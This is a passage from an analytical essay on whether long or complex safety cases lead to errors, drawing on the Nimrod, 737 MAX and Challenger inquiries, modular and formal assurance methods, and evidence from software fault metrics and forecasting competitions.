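Even a reliable count of flaws would not show whether safety cases prevent accidents. Habli and colleagues found little evidence on that question, and what they found is weak. They regard reports of successful projects as little more than detailed anecdotes. The main review of whether assurance cases work relied on published literature and interviews with practitioners, and the literature contained very little systematic testing. Some critics think engineers would do better to follow detailed technical standards, and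 there is not enough evidence to rule that out. Habli and colleagues add that weak evidence does not mean safety cases are worthless, since almost every other safety activity is just as hard to evaluate.

They propose comparing rival explanations of how a safety case changes what engineers do. One is the McDermid Square, a diagram from a British defence standard, according to which the argument and evidence should be more extensive when the problem or the solution is less familiar. The benefit of detail would then vary between systems. They hypothesise that a clearer and more rigorous argument would make almost no difference to the safety record of ordinary wheel-braking software on a piloted airliner, but would reduce accidents and other safety events for software that steers an unmanned aircraft along the ground. Too much rigour might do harm even in the second case, if mathematical notation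 made it harder for the people involved to communicate.

To test this, researchers would compare a structured safety case with a simple hazard log and with the records that aviation guidelines already require. They would first look for changes in how well engineers understood the software's hazards, then count safety events over five years of operation. Since industry might not pay for such a study, Habli and colleagues think it would be more practical to observe how engineers use safety cases in real projects. They warn that a case study written only to illustrate a method cannot show that the method works elsewhere.

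### Separating safety from confidence

Attempts to simplify safety cases could help test whether complexity itself causes flaws. If it does, simplifying a case without changing the system should reduce the flaws.

Engineers have long had reasons to try to shorten safety cases. Wilson, Kelly and McDermid, in *Safety Case Development*, observed that the volume of detailed analysis can obscure the main argument. When they studied industrial safety cases, they always had to add notes and cross-references to bring out the structure, and they often then found a convincing argument. They did not think most safety cases were flawed, but they expected poor structure to do more damage later, when engineers changed the system and could not tell which parts of the safety case the change affected. If they are right, an inspection of newly written safety cases would miss much of the harm that complexity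 does.

Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues argued in *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* (2011) that safety arguments grew too long because their writers tended to include anything that might bear on safety. Writers also sometimes left out necessary parts, because nobody noticed the gaps among so much other material. The paper proposed separating risk from confidence, which Hawkins still recommends, by writing a safety argument and linking it to a confidence argument.

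The safety argument contains only claims about the system and its parts, and each claim must help explain how the design controls a hazard. The argument may cite test reports as evidence but may not include claims about the testers' competence. Every point where the argument assumes something is then marked. The assumption may be that a set of subclaims is enough to support a conclusion, that background information such as a list of hazards is correct, or that a piece of evidence is good enough.

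Each mark leads to a part of the confidence argument, where the authors do three things:

- give reasons to believe what the safety argument takes for granted
- show that they have identified the remaining gaps in their knowledge
- explain why those gaps are acceptable, either because contrary evidence is unlikely to exist or because the rest of the argument hardly depends on the point

Hawkins and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary insulin pump. The top-level claim is that the pump is adequately safe for routine use, and five subclaims cover low blood sugar, high blood sugar, electric shock, infection and allergic reactions. One of the marks is on the pump's design document, because the whole argument could be wrong if the document did not describe the real pump.

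The confidence argument for that mark addresses whether the word processor could have corrupted the document. The answer is based on two claims, that nobody has reported such a fault in the software and that tests on the finished pump would reveal a mistake in the document anyway. The confidence argument also addresses whether a patient might alter the pump. Here the answer is that there are no reports of patients doing so, and that the pump's own checks would probably detect the change and sound an alarm. None of this is in the safety argument, so a doctor who wants to know how the pump prevents an overdose does not have to read it.

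The main argument gets shorter, but the whole safety case may not. The two diagrams of the pump's safety argument contain 11 claims and ten marks. Three marks are on steps of reasoning, and the published template for each has at least four claims. The other seven are on background information, for which Hawkins and colleagues adapt a template with nine claims. Filling in the templates for all ten marks would take 75 claims, before adding any about specific gaps. A mixed argument would have included some of that material too, but probably not all of it. Hawkins and colleagues accept that people writing large safety cases may have to argue only for the most important marks, and they advise care in choosing which to leave out.

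Their evidence for the method is "preliminary experience", in which they say it brought greater clarity and a smaller core argument, but they give no figures. Moving material elsewhere would be expected to shrink the core, so its smaller size does not show that reviewers find more flaws or that authors make fewer.

Separating the safety argument from the confidence argument could even hide a flaw from someone who read only the safety argument. The pump's safety case distinguishes between insulin that the patient has requested and insulin that the pump delivers unprompted. Some pumps accept instructions over Bluetooth, and it may be unclear which category an attacker's instruction belongs to. That doubt is in the confidence argument. Omitting the confidence argument to save space would leave the safety argument looking just as complete.

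Hawkins used a similar pump in 2025 to explain his later method. The list started with three hazards, and a challenge based on experience with earlier pumps added a fourth, allergic reactions. It did not include electric shock, which had been on the 2011 list. Both are teaching examples and the pumps may differ, but as in the experiment with the car that wouldn't start, a reader who saw only the later list would have no reason to suspect that anything was missing.

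The later method can also shorten what people read without losing information. Once the authors have answered a challenge, they can hide it from the main diagram but keep it in a separate view. A reader sees the uncluttered argument first, and a reviewer can still check which doubts the authors considered and how they answered them.

### Dividing a safety case into modules

Another approach is to divide one large safety case into several smaller ones. Kelly's *Managing Complex Safety Cases* borrows this idea from software engineering, where programmers build large programs from modules that interact in specified ways. For each safety module, engineers state which claims it supports, what evidence it contains, what conditions it assumes and what it needs from other modules. When one module relies on another, they record the arrangement in a contract and check that the modules' assumptions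 agree. The assumptions would conflict if, for example, a software module assumed that operators would use a system in one way and the main argument assumed another.

Kelly's example is a system with three safety functions. The main module contains the claim that the system is safe because each function is safe, with references to other modules for the arguments about two of the functions. The claim about the third function has no support yet. This reasoning works only if the functions are independent, so another module has to contain an argument that they are.

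Modules let several teams write a safety case at once. They can also reduce the work of checking changes, which Wilson and colleagues expected to introduce flaws. If engineers replace one component and its module still meets the contract, reviewers should not have to reread the whole case.

However, safety depends on how the parts behave together. Kelly warns that authors may overlook interactions between modules, or that two teams may each assume the other is dealing with a hazard. Authors may also put too much effort into one module and too little into another that it depends on. The whole-airspace arguments had this kind of gap, because they covered each region but left out the handovers between regions.

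In the collider case, four engineers each wrote the argument for one part of the protection system. They met regularly to avoid such gaps by looking for dependencies between their branches. One branch relied on blocks of material that absorb stray particles. The evidence showed that the blocks could absorb a normal beam, but the part of the system responsible for them did not control how tightly packed the particles were, so the claim depended on something outside that branch. The engineers added six links between branches, all attached to defeaters or to claims just below them. Without the defeaters, each branch would have been shorter and the links harder to find.

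Kelly illustrates the benefits of modules but does not measure them. Fenn, Hawkins and colleagues, in *Safety Case Composition Using Contracts*, refined the contracts after feedback from an industrial case study, so the method has had some practical use. Such a study can show whether engineers are able to write modular cases, but showing that these cases contain fewer flaws would require comparing them with undivided ones. Habli and colleagues say it is still an open question how widely industry will adopt modular cases.

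### Standard steps and formal logic

Authors can also simplify an argument by using only a few kinds of step. Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 method has five: dividing a claim into parts, making a vague claim precise, replacing a claim about one thing with a claim about something equivalent, calculating one value from others, and connecting a claim to evidence. A reviewer can then learn which questions to ask about each kind, such as whether the parts of a divided claim cover everything.

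Argument patterns are larger templates for reuse. For example, an author might take a standard argument that a risk is as low as reasonably practicable and fill in the details of a particular system. Habli and colleagues note that there are very few reports of engineers reusing patterns, especially between organisations, mainly because few people publish their experiences. So there is little evidence on whether patterns reduce mistakes. A standard step can also be the wrong one or have a gap. The coding company took the ordinary step of dividing cyber risk into three parts, but left out the danger of insecure code.

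Standard steps make it easier to translate an argument into formal logic, so that a computer can check whether the conclusion follows. Rushby argues that this would let human experts spend their time on the parts that need their judgment. Graydon's *Formal Assurance Arguments* surveyed 20 papers that proposed some kind of formalisation. Six claimed or implied that automatic checks would justify more confidence in an argument, but none of the 20 offered substantial evidence of a benefit.

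Only one paper tried to show that real arguments contain the errors a computer would catch, and it cited the inspection by Greenwell and colleagues. Graydon went through the seven kinds of fallacy they had found and concluded that none was strictly formal. A reader can detect a strictly formal fallacy even after replacing every term with a meaningless symbol. But a reviewer has to know something about air traffic to spot the missing handovers between controllers. In Graydon's example, a program is given the facts that banks are next to rivers and that the Desert Bank is a bank, and it concludes that the Desert Bank is next to a river. The logic is valid, but the word "bank" has two meanings.

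Formalising part of an argument can also leave human reviewers with too little information to judge it. Suppose they see only the informal parts, and learn that engineers timed a program on the false assumption that nothing would interrupt it. They can't tell whether this matters without seeing how the rest of the argument uses the timing. Many managers, mechanical engineers and safety assessors cannot read formal logic. If formalisation led them to make more safety errors than a computer caught by checking the formal parts, it would make the system less safe.

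Engineers may not see size as their main problem. In *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018), practitioners mainly mentioned a lack of software tools, poor integration with the rest of their work and a shortage of experienced people, though they did suggest writing more direct arguments as part of the solution.

Graydon describes several experiments that would be much more practical than waiting for accidents. Researchers could give people from different professions either the formal or the ordinary version of an argument, and measure how quickly they read it and how much they understood. They could also ask several assessors whether the evidence was good enough. If the assessors gave very different answers, at least some of them would have to be wrong, even though nobody would know the right answer. Researchers could make the same comparisons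 for an argument before and after its authors divided it into modules or moved its confidence claims elsewhere.

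## What accident investigations say about long safety cases

Nobody has run a proper experiment comparing long and short safety cases, so critics of long ones usually point to accidents. Their main example is a Royal Air Force Nimrod that exploded over Afghanistan in 2006. Charles Haddon-Cave led a two-year inquiry into the loss, and his report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), is probably the best-known account of a safety case that failed.

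### The loss of XV230

Nimrod XV230, a reconnaissance aircraft based on the Comet airliner, was the first Nimrod to enter service, in October 1969. On 2 September 2006 it refuelled in mid-air over southern Afghanistan, and within 90 seconds of finishing, the crew had two warnings of fire or smoke. Haddon-Cave (2013) recounts in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* that the pilots turned towards Kandahar airfield, but the fire was in a part of the fuselage that nobody could reach and that had no automatic fire suppression. XV230 exploded six minutes after the first warning, killing all 14 people on board.

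Fuel had touched a pipe, the cross-feed duct, that carried air at about 400 degrees. Designers had created the danger in three stages. They fitted the duct in about 1969, connected an extra air-conditioning system to it in about 1979 and added permanent equipment for refuelling in flight in about 1989. Haddon-Cave concluded that the fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling. If so, no part of the aircraft had broken, as the Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* points out. (The Ministry of Defence set up the authority after the inquiry.)

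The Nimrod's safety case should have caught this. Regulations introduced in September 2002 required one for every military aircraft, and work on the Nimrod's lasted from 2001 to 2005. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases. The ministry's Nimrod project team carried out the third, and the defence technology company QinetiQ was the independent adviser.

According to the executive summary of the inquiry's report, which appears in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE Systems left 40 percent of the hazards "open" and 30 percent "unclassified". Hazard H73, the risk of fire from the cross-feed duct, was in both groups. The inquiry also found that BAE Systems staff gave the impression at handover meetings in 2004 that they had finished the job, and deliberately kept quiet about how many hazards remained. The project team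 did not read the reports carefully, and QinetiQ approved the work without reading any of them. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, recalled that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon.

The project team then had to judge the outstanding hazards itself, and it rated H73 "tolerable". According to Army Technology, George Baber, who had led the team, told the inquest that they had graded an explosion in that compartment "improbable" and should have graded it higher. The ministry's own staff made the final misjudgment about the fatal hazard, although Haddon-Cave called the safety case "entirely outsourced" in his 2017 speech.

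Some of the errors were plain mistakes of fact. The Military Aviation Authority's manual lists these:

| Claim in the safety case | The facts |
|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system protected the compartment. | The compartment had neither. |
| Crews used the cross-feed duct only to start the engines. | They routinely used it throughout the flight. |
| Insulation kept the surface of the hot ducts cooler than the air inside. | The insulation had gaps, was in poor condition in places and was missing from some parts. |
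| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours. | Couplings leaked about 30 times a year in 1988, and operational aircraft had a leak every fortnight by 2006. |

Haddon-Cave attributed the carelessness to a belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway", because the fleet had flown for 30 years. That record was weaker evidence than it seemed, because engineers had added the refuelling equipment only after the first 20 years and the RAF had begun using the aircraft much more heavily in the late 1990s.

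### Twelve complaints and six principles

Haddon-Cave also listed twelve faults in military safety cases generally. The table groups them by the main kind of problem each describes.

| Complaint | What goes wrong | Kind of problem |
|---|---|---|
| Bureaucratic length | Authors include repetitive detail, often to justify an invoice. | Complexity |
| Obscure language | Readers can't follow the text. | Complexity |
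| Wood for the trees | Minor hazards get as much attention as catastrophic ones. | Complexity |
| Disproportion | The work costs too much for the risks involved. | Partly complexity |
| Archaeology | Authors compile design papers from decades ago. | Missing facts |
| Ignoring age | Authors describe the aircraft as designed, without its wear. | Missing facts |
| Lack of operator input | The people who fly and repair the aircraft take little part. | Missing facts, ownership |
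| Routine outsourcing | Consultants who may never have seen the aircraft write the case. | Ownership |
| Not living documents | The finished case stays on a shelf. | Ownership |
| Compliance only | Authors write to satisfy a rule. | Motive |
| Self-fulfilling prophecy | Authors set out to show that the aircraft is safe. | Motive |
| Process audits | Auditors check procedures and ignore the content. | Weak review |

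Only three of the twelve are clearly about complexity, and a fourth partly is. Haddon-Cave's remedy emphasizes complexity more. He wanted the ministry to replace safety cases with "Risk Cases" that followed six principles: succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and document-lite. At least three of these call for shorter or plainer text. "Home-grown" deals with ownership, but none of the six directly requires anyone to check the facts. His other recommendations partly fill that gap by giving the people who fly and maintain the aircraft a major role in writing the case.

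In 2017 he called safety cases invaluable if properly used, but he warned engineers of a "false comfort in complexity" and described argument diagrams that were yards long.

Lord Cullen's inquiry into the 1999 rail crash at Ladbroke Grove in London, which killed 31 people, had already heard similar complaints. Cullen noted that safety cases tended to become bureaucratic. Witnesses told him that outside consultants wrote safety cases to satisfy the regulations, and that auditors followed paper trails without asking whether the safety case itself was adequate.

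### Would a shorter safety case have saved the aircraft?

Shortening the Nimrod's safety case would not have corrected any of the four factual errors. Each was a single claim that could also have appeared in a ten-page document. Anyone who flew the aircraft could have corrected the claim about the duct, but the authors did not involve the crews and engineers at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrod's base, and very few people there knew the safety case existed.

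Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss, and Hawkins takes this as support for the view that safety cases are crucial if people use them well. A competent safety case would also have been longer, because its author would have had to investigate the hazards that BAE Systems left open and record the evidence for closing each one.

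The safety case's length may have done harm by discouraging people from reading it. A one-page summary stating that 40 percent of the hazards were still open would have been hard to overlook. But the summary of the inquiry's report attributes the failure to read the safety case to complacency and poor supervision, and does not mention its length. People who approve a long report without opening it might do the same with a short one.

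The project team was also overloaded. *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction*, a chapter of the inquiry's report, describes a ministry department that had to cut its costs by 20 percent in about five years while repeatedly reorganising. The department removed a layer of supervision above Baber, who said he had felt abandoned. A long document does more harm in such a department because the staff have too little time to deal with it.

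The complexity of the organisation struck Haddon-Cave most. He joked in 2013 that the ministry had more committees and working parties dealing with safety than the United Nations, and he had difficulty working out who was responsible for what. Counting the pages or claims in a safety case can't measure this kind of complexity, and a ministry could shorten every safety case without changing it.

Two other sources suggest that the worst faults in the Nimrod safety case don't depend on length. The Military Aviation Authority's manual lists eight problems that Britain's Health and Safety Executive found in poor safety cases, having reviewed many as a regulator. They include assertions in place of reasoning, hidden assumptions, unidentified hazards and unclear ownership, but not length. The list doesn't show how often each problem occurred, though it draws on routine reviews and not only on disasters.

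The other source, the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, compares a butcher's food-safety plan with the Nimrod's safety case. The comparison is by Hugh Pennington, a microbiologist who investigated a deadly outbreak of *E. coli* in Wales in 2005. The plan contained untrue statements and committed the butcher to cooling meat at a physically impossible speed. It did not cover the handling of bought-in products, where the errors that caused the outbreak occurred. Inspectors missed these faults. A butcher's shop is far simpler to analyse than a military aircraft, yet its plan went wrong in much the same ways.

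### The Boeing 737 MAX

The crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, further support the suspicion about complexity. Together they killed 346 people. In both, a faulty reading from one sensor triggered software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down.

Boeing, like other American manufacturers, sent the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) a large set of safety assessments and other documents rather than one overall safety case for the aircraft. Its engineers had considered what would happen if MCAS activated by mistake. They assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds, so they rated the effect in normal flight as "major", two grades below "catastrophic". American rules do not allow any single fault to have a catastrophic effect, but they do allow one to have a major effect,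 so MCAS could depend on one sensor.

This argument had only a few steps, all of which depended on how pilots would react. In *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had tested its assumption about pilots' reactions in a simulator by reproducing the tail movement MCAS would cause. The tests left out the other alarms a faulty sensor would set off. In the accidents, the crews also faced a shaking control column, which warns of a stall, and conflicting instrument readings, and they did not respond as Boeing had assumed.

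The amount of documentation made the weakness harder to find. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of aviation authorities from several countries, reported in October 2019 that the certification documents contained no evaluation of MCAS as a complete function. The panel found the documents so extensive and fragmented that it was difficult to tell whether the aircraft met the rules. During development, Boeing had also increased how far MCAS could move part of the tail in one activation, from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The US Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that key FAA certification engineers had not known about the change.

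In this case, difficulty of checking was the measure of complexity that mattered. A reviewer had to combine the number of sensors, the size of the movement and the assumption about pilots to see the danger, and each was in a different place. A page that brought the three together would have made the documentation slightly longer and much easier to check. Splitting a safety case into modules carries the same risk if nobody writes such a page.

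### Challenger

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. Cold weather had stiffened the rubber O-rings that sealed a joint in one of the booster rockets, and hot gas escaped through the joint. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated the accident. In an appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on the Reliability of the Shuttle* (1986), he wrote that NASA managers put the probability of losing a shuttle at about one in 100,000 per flight, while engineers gave figures closer to one in 100.

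The managers' reasoning was short. Past rockets had failed far more often than one time in 100,000, but those rockets had carried no people. According to one NASA document, the shuttle's probability of success was necessarily very close to one because it had a crew. Carrying a crew makes reliability more important, but it isn't evidence that the rocket is reliable.

Officials had an equally brief argument about the seals. On an earlier flight, hot gas had eroded an O-ring a third of the way through its radius. In a test, a ring had failed only when cut a full radius deep, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that the designers had expected no erosion. If a beam in a bridge cracks a third of the way through under normal traffic, the design has failed, even if the bridge is still standing.

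Challenger was lost on the shuttle programme's 25th mission. If the risk had been one in 100,000 per flight, the chance of at least one loss in 25 flights would have been about one in 4,000. With a risk of one in 100, it would have been about 22 percent. The accident was therefore almost 900 times more likely on the engineers' figure than on the managers'. (NASA eventually flew 135 missions and lost two shuttles.)

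Challenger shows that a short argument can be badly wrong, but not that short arguments are worse than long ones. NASA also had plenty of long documents, including lists of critical parts that had recorded since 1982 that a failure of this joint could destroy the shuttle. The reassurance came from a simple argument that was easy to repeat.

Summaries can create a similar problem. Haddon-Cave included "PowerPoint engineering" among twelve parallels he found between the Nimrod case and the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003. During Columbia's last flight, engineers used slides to brief managers about a piece of foam that had hit the wing. The investigators criticised one slide for giving a reassuring title to uncertain results. The slide's last line showed that the foam was 640 times as large as the pieces in the tests the engineers relied on.

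### Leveson's case against arguing for safety

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, offers an explanation for such failures that does not depend on length. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011), she argues that safety cases invite confirmation bias. People who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that supports this conclusion and to interpret unclear evidence in its favour, so they usually find a way to make the argument.

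Leveson proposes that safety specialists instead try to show that the system is unsafe. The designers already believe it is safe, so repeating their reasons adds little, while searching for ways it could cause harm might reveal something new. A safety case based on such a search would probably be longer. The assurance case for CERN's collider had 105 defeaters because its writers looked for doubts.

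Leveson (2014) doubts that outside review would solve the problem. In *NYTimes*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, she wrote that reviewers have the same bias as authors and that regulators would need impractical amounts of expertise to judge every argument individually. She prefers rules based on past experience. In a later message, she added that engineers who have to follow a set process can't choose which evidence to show the regulator.

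Defenders of safety cases accept part of this criticism. Habli and colleagues consider the risk of confirmation bias credible, but they reject the idea that engineers always write safety cases at the end of development. Peter Wilkinson, in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, agrees that the bias is important and says this is why British and Australian offshore regulators challenge safety cases so rigorously. He helped develop both countries' systems, so he has experience of them and a stake in their reputation. He thinks Leveson relies too heavily on the Nimrod, whose safety case he regards as seriously flawed, and says experienced regulators already follow most of her recommendations.

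The Nimrod case shows how much this reply depends on the quality of the challenge. The project formally had an independent adviser, but the adviser approved reports it had not read. Leveson's alternative has a similar weakness, because people can also follow a set process without thinking, as in the "compliance only" exercises that Haddon-Cave criticised. According to Wilkinson, Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Piper Alpha explosion concluded that prescriptive rules alone were not enough for offshore oil. *Moving From SMS to Safety Case* (Zotov, 2021) also discusses an offshore firefighting regulation that seemed sensible but was counter-productive, because aiming the available water where it mattered would have been much more effective.

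Both sides have used accident statistics, but major accidents are too rare for the statistics to settle much. Leveson wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson objected that she gave no source and that published North Sea data did not support her claim. Zotov makes the opposite claim, that major accidents kept happening in the North Sea until safety cases came in and then stopped. But a region with a one in ten chance of a major accident each year would have about a 12 percent chance of going 20 years without one, even if nothing improved. British operators also made many other changes after Piper Alpha, so a real improvement might have had other causes.

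A 2003 literature review by the consultancy Vectra for the Health and Safety Executive offers slightly better evidence. As Wilkinson quotes it, the review found good support for the view that the offshore rules had improved how companies identified and controlled hazards. Some companies had never examined their operations in such a structured way. The review found mixed views about whether the rules improved safety culture.

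### Safety work that cannot reveal danger

Safety researchers Drew Rae and Rob Alexander describe a related problem in *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety* (2017). Probative blindness occurs when a safety activity gives people confidence out of proportion to what it reveals about the system. The people doing the work may be sincere and competent, but the activity would have produced much the same reassuring result even if the system had been dangerous.

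Suppose a reviewer is 90 percent confident that a system is safe. Auditors then check that its safety documents are complete, an audit that 98 percent of safe systems and 95 percent of dangerous ones would pass. If the system passes, the reviewer's confidence should rise only to 90.3 percent. Passing ten such audits would raise it to 92.5 percent, even if the audits were independent. If the system instead passed a single test that 98 percent of safe systems but only 20 percent of dangerous ones would pass, the reviewer's confidence should rise to 97.8 percent. The ten audits would fill far more pages than the test, so a reader who judged by volume would find them more convincing.

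This explains much of what went wrong in the three accidents. A team documenting what it thinks it already knows, as the Nimrod's was, will rarely discover that it is wrong. Boeing's simulator tests couldn't show how pilots would cope with several alarms at once, because the tests didn't include those alarms. NASA officials treated even damage to a seal as evidence of a safety margin. The Nimrod and Boeing examples involved a lot of documentation and the NASA example very little, so probative blindness does not require a long argument. Length makes it worse when people add uninformative material and readers mistake it for evidence.

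A reviewer can test for the problem by asking what result of the activity would have changed the decision. If the authors can't describe one, the activity deserves little weight, however thoroughly they recorded it.

### The systems that nobody investigates

Rae and Alexander drew on past accidents, as Haddon-Cave and Feynman did. An inquiry begins after a failure, so it can't show how common the same faults are in systems that never fail. No one has counted the long, badly written and outsourced safety cases for aircraft that flew safely until retirement.

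Accident reports make it easy to blame disasters on long safety cases. Suppose that 900 systems have long safety cases and 1 percent of them suffer a disaster, while 100 systems have short ones and 2 percent of them do. Inquiries would then examine nine disasters with long safety cases and two with short ones. Somebody who read all eleven reports would probably conclude that long safety cases are dangerous, even though systems with short ones failed at twice the rate.

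Knowing the outcome also changes how investigators judge earlier decisions. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people a description of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas. Readers who didn't know the result put the probability of a British victory at about 34 percent on average. Readers who were told that the British had won estimated that a victory had seemed about 57 percent likely beforehand. An investigator who knows that a hot pipe destroyed an aircraft will likewise find it hard to imagine how Hazard H73 looked among all the other hazards in 2004.

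Haddon-Cave's terms of reference, which appear on a critic's website, *The validity of the Nimrod Review (2009)*, required him to examine the safety case and the responses to earlier incidents that might have revealed the risk. This was reasonable, but it encouraged him to look back from the accident and focus on warnings that turned out to matter. The sociologist Diane Vaughan tried to correct for this in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) by reconstructing what engineers and managers knew at each stage. She concluded that they had gradually come to accept damage to the seals as normal, through decisions that seemed reasonable to them at the time. She called this the normalisation of deviance, a phrase Haddon-Cave later applied to the Nimrod's fuel leaks.

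Some findings about the Nimrod hardly depend on hindsight. The compartment had no fire suppression system before the crash, and anyone could have counted the open hazards in 2004. Haddon-Cave's conclusion that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss is less certain. A careful team might have identified the hazard and still underestimated it, or recommended a repair that the ministry postponed.

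Other Nimrods of the same type flew under the same safety case, and most never caught fire. The argument had failed for all of them, but an inquiry into the safety case began only after one exploded. Researchers could find such failures without waiting for an accident by taking a random sample of safety cases, long and short, and comparing their factual claims with the equipment and maintenance records. On the Nimrod, someone who looked inside the compartment could have seen that the fire suppression system did not exist.

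## Complexity and error in software, forecasts, nuclear risk estimates and proofs

Nobody has published a study measuring both complexity and error in a sample of safety cases, but researchers in other fields have. Software engineers have the most data, because a computer can measure a program's complexity and users report its faults.

### Complicated programs and large programs

Many programs consist of units called classes, each of which holds some data and the procedures that work on it. By the late 1990s researchers had devised many measures of how complicated a class is, such as coupling, the number of other classes it is connected to. Several studies had found that classes with high scores were more likely to be faulty. In *The Confounding Effect of Class Size on the Validity of Object-oriented Metrics* (1999; journal version 2001), El Emam, Benlarbi and Goel suspected that these measures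 were mostly measuring class size. A long class tends to have more connections, and it has more lines in which a programmer can make a mistake.

They explained the problem with invented figures for 220 classes:

| | High coupling | Low coupling |
|---|---|---|
| Large classes | 90 faulty out of 99 (91%) | 10 faulty out of 11 (91%) |
| Small classes | 1 faulty out of 11 (9%) | 9 faulty out of 99 (9%) |
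| All classes | 91 faulty out of 110 (83%) | 19 faulty out of 110 (17%) |

Overall, software classes with high coupling are almost five times as likely to be faulty as other classes. But among classes of similar size, coupling makes no difference. The overall gap appears only because most highly coupled classes are large, and large classes are more often faulty. Long safety cases can similarly look dangerous because hazardous systems need them.

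El Emam and colleagues then studied 174 real classes from a telecommunications program that 14 programmers had written. Developers had traced failures in use to 192 faults in 70 of the classes. For each measure, the table shows the number that multiplies the odds of a class being faulty when the measure rises by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation. A value of 1 means no effect.

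| Measure of complexity | Ignoring size | Allowing for size |
|---|---|---|
| Methods, weighted by how many paths run through them | 1.74 | 0.80 |
| Other classes it is connected to | 1.39 | 1.02 |
| Methods it can call on | 1.84 | 0.73 |
| Methods that share no data | 1.33 | 1.11 |
| Methods added to those it inherits | 1.98 | 0.97 |

All five measures predicted faults when the researchers did not control for size. After they controlled for it, none of the effects was statistically distinguishable from zero, but a similar rise in the number of lines of code still multiplied the odds of a fault by 1.9 to 2.8.

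Later results are more mixed. *Does class size matter?* (Tahir, Bennin and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2010 study in which complexity measures added nothing to a simple count of lines, and a 2014 study of six open-source systems that also found a strong effect of size. But in the paper's own analysis of 23 systems, size consistently explained part of the link with faults for only one of seven measures, coupling, and results for the others varied from system to system. Researchers still use the test that El Emam's team proposed, which is whether a complexity measure is still associated with problems after allowing for size. *Rethinking Complexity Metrics for LLM-Integrated Applications* (2026) calls this the gold standard for any new measure.

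Evanco (2003), in *Comments on "The confounding effect of class size"*, objected to adjusting for class size, because a confounding factor has to come before the thing it confounds and size does not. Suppose a programmer who connects a class to many others has to write extra code to manage the connections, and some of that code is faulty. Coupling would then cause faults by making the class longer, and comparing classes of equal length would hide this effect. A manager who only wants to predict which classes will fail could still count lines and ignore coupling, but a designer who wants fewer faults would have to take coupling into account.

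Size predicts faults in most of this research, but that is a weaker finding than it sounds. If every line has a one in 1,000 chance of containing a fault, a class of 100 lines has about a 10 percent chance of containing at least one, and a class of 1,000 lines has a 63 percent chance. Each line is equally reliable in both. Dividing the large class into ten small ones would make each class look better, but the program would still contain one fault on average. (Short methods may have other benefits. *An Empirical Study on Maintainable Method Size in Java* (2022) found that methods of up to 24 lines were easier to read, test and maintain.)

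The same reasoning applies to a safety case divided into modules. The software research gives good reason to expect a larger safety case to contain more flaws, but little reason to expect each claim to be less reliable. The extra flaws would matter more in a conjunctive argument than in a layered one.

### Simple and complex forecasts

Forecasters can test the effect of complexity more directly by giving a simple method and a complex one the same data and checking which predicts more accurately. Green and Armstrong (2015) reviewed 32 papers containing 97 such comparisons. They spent two years looking for every comparison they could find, according to *Changing the paradigm for business forecasting (Part 4 of 12)* (2016), a blog post by SAS, which sells forecasting software.

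None of the 32 papers showed, on balance, that complexity made forecasts more accurate. In the 25 papers that gave figures, complex methods had 27 percent more error on average than simple ones.

One cause is overfitting, in which a method treats accidents of the past as patterns. Suppose a burst pipe closed the shop for a week in March. A model with enough adjustable numbers can reproduce the March dip exactly, and will then predict another next March. A simple average fits the old figures less closely but is less likely to make this mistake.

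Green and Armstrong called forecasting simple if decision-makers could easily understand the method, how it represents existing knowledge, the relationships inside the models, and the relationships among models, forecasts and decisions. This definition does not depend on the number of parts. Averaging five forecasts takes more work than making one, but an average is easy to understand. Their finding is therefore closer to a warning about arguments that are hard to check than to a warning about long ones.

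This broad definition is also a weakness. Two reviewers could disagree about whether a manager would easily understand a given method, and a reviewer who already knew the results might be tempted to label the losing method complex. An average across 25 papers is also weak evidence of how well the best complex methods perform.

Forecasting competitions avoid some of these problems, because the organisers keep the outcomes secret until everyone has submitted a forecast. The statistician Spyros Makridakis has run a series of them. The Global Treasurer's *"Simple" forecasting methods are still better* (2018) reports on a study in which he and his colleagues compared eight machine-learning methods with eight simpler statistical ones, and the simpler ones did better. But a more complicated method won the M4 competition, which he held the same year with 100,000 data series. The winner combined a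 neural network with a traditional statistical method and had almost 10 percent less error than the organisers' main benchmark, an average of three simple forecasts. Most of the other leading entries also combined several methods, while the entries that used only machine learning did badly.

Machine learning methods dominated the top places in the 2020 M5 forecasting competition, which used Walmart sales data. The winner's error was more than 20 percent lower than the best simple benchmark's, but fewer than one team in ten beat that benchmark. So Green and Armstrong could be right that complexity usually makes forecasts worse, even though the best forecasts are now complex.

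The teams that won could try many complicated models on past sales and discard those that performed badly. People writing a safety case for a rare catastrophe can't do this, because there are hardly any past catastrophes to test their reasoning against. But the success of combined forecasts supports layered arguments, since errors in separate forecasts partly cancel out if they have different causes.

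### Reactor accidents, calculated and counted

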